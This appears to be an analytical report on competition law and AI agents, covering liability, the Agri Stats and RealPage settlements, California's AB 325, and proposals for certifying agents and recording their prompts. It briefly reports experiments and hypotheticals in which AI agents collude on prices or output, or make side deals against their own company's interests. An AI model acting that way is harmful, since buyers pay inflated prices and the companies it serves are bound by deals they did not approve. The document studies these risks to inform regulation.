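An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court can't fine it. Courts have to decide when its conduct counts as the conduct of the company using it. The rules for human employees suggest that it often will. In 1972, an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after its purchasing agent threatened to boycott a supplier, although his managers had told him not to. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company can be liable when someone authorised to act for it colludes without its managers' knowledge.

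A company that rents its agent from a vendor might argue that the vendor was an outside contractor. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a company can be liable for a contractor's collusion if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, also expect regulators to ask what a company could have predicted or prevented. They conclude that a company can't escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision. If so, ignorance becomes a weaker defence as more experiments are published in which agents collude.

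The vendor may be liable too. Suarez, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI*, note that EU courts upheld a fine against AC-Treuhand, a company that helped a cartel in heat stabilisers without selling any itself. They also describe a defence from British cases for a company that gives information to an intermediary without knowing it will be passed to a rival. In that case, only the intermediary and the rival are liable.

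Criminal cases are harder because prosecutors have to prove intent. Hilton's purchasing agent was a person who knew what he was threatening, but when an AI agent sets a price floor, a jury might find that no person knew what it was doing.

When an agent makes a side deal against its own company's interests, the company may still be bound by the contract. Most American states have a law under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. To undo the deal, the company would need a reason other than the lack of human review, such as fraud.

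### Agri Stats

Competitors can also share information through a company that serves all of them. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Agri Stats collected data from American meat processors' accounting systems, checked it and sent it back to them in reports on prices, output and costs. The reports usually named each company and ranked it against the others, and the weekly ones used data no more than 13 days old. A sales report might show a processor that it was selling chicken breast below the national average price, and how much more it could earn by charging the average. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocery stores or restaurants.

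The participating processors accounted for more than 90% of American chicken and turkey sales and 80% of pork sales, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*. The group also says that individual Agri Stats employees simultaneously advised several competing processors to raise their prices.

The government sued in 2023 under Section 1. Its case was about the exchange of information, so it didn't have to prove that the processors had agreed on a price. It alleged that they used the reports to follow one another's production and keep output below competitive levels.

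The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that when the reports marked a price as low, processors were nearly twice as likely to raise it as they were to cut a price marked as high. After the pork and turkey reports stopped, prices fell by up to 14.7% for pork and 13.6% for turkey, after he accounted for other influences. But Agri Stats had stopped those reports because of private lawsuits, which may also have made processors more careful about their prices. The bacon figures are more persuasive, because prices rose by over 20% after Agri Stats started reporting on bacon and fell by 8.6% after it stopped. The two sides settled, so these estimates were not tested at trial.

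Clough (2026) reported in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* that the court gave the settlement final approval in September. Agri Stats must stop its sales reports, sell most of its other reports to buyers as well as processors, and accept a monitor for seven years. Its data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if they reflect production decisions. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*, Agri Stats admitted nothing and pays the states $350,000.

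The delays may hinder collusion less than they appear to. Even if two sellers need 12 weeks to respond to a price cut, collusion can last with a weekly discount factor as low as 0.94, and an interest rate of 10% a year implies a factor of about 0.998. Combining companies' figures probably hinders collusion more, since processors then can't easily tell who raised output. But some of the combined figures may include only three processors, one of which can supply 70% of the data.

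American authorities used to give companies more specific protection. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) describes guidance for the healthcare industry, often used in other industries, that treated exchanges of data as low-risk if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023 as outdated. The settlement is looser on these points, though it adds a monitor and access for buyers.

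Private cases have also mostly ended in settlements. In August, a judge cancelled a pork trial after Agri Stats reached deals in principle with the remaining plaintiffs (Koenig, 2026, *Agri Stats Deals Close Out Pork Trial*). In November, another judge approved about $90 million in settlements that turkey buyers had reached with six producers and Agri Stats (Wood, 2026, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*). Other turkey buyers can still take some claims against Tyson and another company to trial (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*).

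### RealPage

Agri Stats showed processors what their rivals were doing. RealPage's software instead gave landlords daily rent recommendations, which they could ignore (Fortune, 2025). The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 American apartments, sets out two legal theories. One is that landlords unlawfully shared confidential data, such as rents on signed leases, through RealPage. The other is that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its pricing with its competitors' by using software that it knew would probably have that effect.

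The second theory is more ambitious because the landlords never have to discuss rents with one another. Each landlord's agreement is with the software company.

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It bars RealPage from using confidential data to help landlords set rents. The settlement did not end North Carolina's own case, according to WSOC-TV. Willow Bridge agreed to a separate proposed settlement in July.

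In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 landlords and managers will pay renters $359.9 million. The landlords deny breaking the law. RealPage isn't part of these settlements and the renters' case against it continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled.

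### When rivals share an AI supplier

Suppose battery suppliers A and B hire the same vendor's agent to plan production, and it uses each supplier's private sales figures to advise the other. This looks a lot like the RealPage case, even if the agent's instructions never mention a cartel. The agent recommends quantities instead of prices, but that makes little difference, since the complaint against Agri Stats also covered output.

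The Willow Bridge settlement also covers training. The company may not use outside pricing software trained on data from properties it doesn't manage, and its own software may not pool data from different owners. A similar rule for supply chains would stop a vendor from training one agent on the confidential records of rival suppliers, even if the agent could no longer look up those records when making decisions. Willow Bridge can't use outside software that limits rent cuts because of competitors' rents. A selling agent trained not to follow rivals' price cuts could raise a similar concern.

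If A and B run separate agents on the same LLM without sharing confidential data, neither theory fits well. The agents may still choose similar prices because they reason alike, but using the same model is not obviously an agreement. Settlements don't bind other courts, so a judge could reject the government's broader theory against RealPage.

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was mostly illegal already. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. Commercial terms include availability and output, so the law can apply to production agents.

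AB 325 also bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing someone to adopt the price or term it recommends. A marketplace might violate this if it hid a shop's drills until the shop accepted the recommended price. The law isn't limited to confidential data, so it can cover software that only reads competitors' websites. It also makes lawsuits under California's antitrust law easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But if two suppliers each build their own agent and the agents watch each other without communicating, these prohibitions don't apply, because the suppliers don't share an algorithm.

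### Too little or too much

A columnist in Mint predicted nine years ago that profit-seeking algorithms would learn to collude and that the law would struggle to stop them. The columnist now worries that legal doctrine "may reach too far".

People who argue that the law covers too little are mostly concerned with silent, or tacit, collusion, which costs buyers as much as explicit collusion. In 1962, Donald Turner wrote that courts can't sensibly punish companies for taking their rivals' likely reactions into account, because no judge could order a manager to ignore those reactions. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that courts should treat tacit collusion as a form of agreement, since sellers can choose not to take part.

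AI agents weaken Turner's objection. A court can order a company to hide rivals' past prices from its agent, or to deduct expected damages from the profit the agent tries to maximise. But cutting a price because a rival did is ordinary competition, so a ban on reacting to rivals would hurt buyers. Hartline and colleagues' regret audit is meant to avoid this problem, but it depends on good cost estimates.

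The opposite worry, that the law will reach too far, is strongest for shared software. Under the government's theory, a landlord can join an agreement with RealPage by using its software, even if the landlord is free to reject the software's advice. If courts applied that theory loosely, a small wholesaler could be sued for buying a popular agent that its rivals also use, and it might then give up an agent that would have saved its customers money. The use of rivals' confidential data is a sensible place to draw the line, because a company can ask its vendor what data an agent uses much more easily than it can predict how an LLM will set prices.

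Competition authorities hadn't settled the matter by December 2026, and the CMA had treated collusion between AI agents only as a theoretical possibility.

### Certificates and records

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that companies should get agents certified before using them. The Willow Bridge settlement already includes a limited certification requirement. If Willow Bridge uses an outside vendor's pricing software, either the vendor must certify that it doesn't use competitors' confidential data or Willow Bridge must accept a monitor. The government may also inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own software.

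That certificate covers what goes into the software, which is much easier to check than how an agent will behave. It is hard to predict an LLM agent's prices from its code, and a certificate based on tests could go out of date when the model or prompt changes. Certification could also favour large vendors that can afford repeated tests, so more rivals might end up using the same supplier.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that companies disclose their pricing agents' prompts and test different wordings before using them. They ran a market with two firms and two products, in which Google's Gemini made the decisions for both firms. The firms divided the products completely within two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but had only partly specialised after five rounds when it was about beating the competitor. Jain and Kiran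 don't report whether buyers paid more.

Publishing prompts could make collusion easier. If company A could read that company B's agent will match any price cut within a minute, A would know that cutting its price is pointless. Giving prompts only to a regulator would be safer, though Fish and colleagues' experiments suggest that a regulator might not notice which of two harmless-looking prompts leads to higher prices. Jain and Kiran also want new guidance with safe harbours for companies whose agents decide independently. Agri Stats illustrates the risk, since a third party ran that exchange too.

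A simpler rule would require each company to record which agent it used, the agent's model and prompt, and what the agent was allowed to sign. European financial rules already require part of this, because investment firms' transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm behind a trading decision. In a supply chain, such records would help a court decide who was responsible and help an investigator rerun the agent.

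A company could keep perfect records and still collude. The records would also contain trade secrets, and keeping them would cost a small shop more per order than a large chain. Regulators could reduce these burdens by leaving the records with each company until an investigation begins, and by exempting agents that only place small orders at posted prices.
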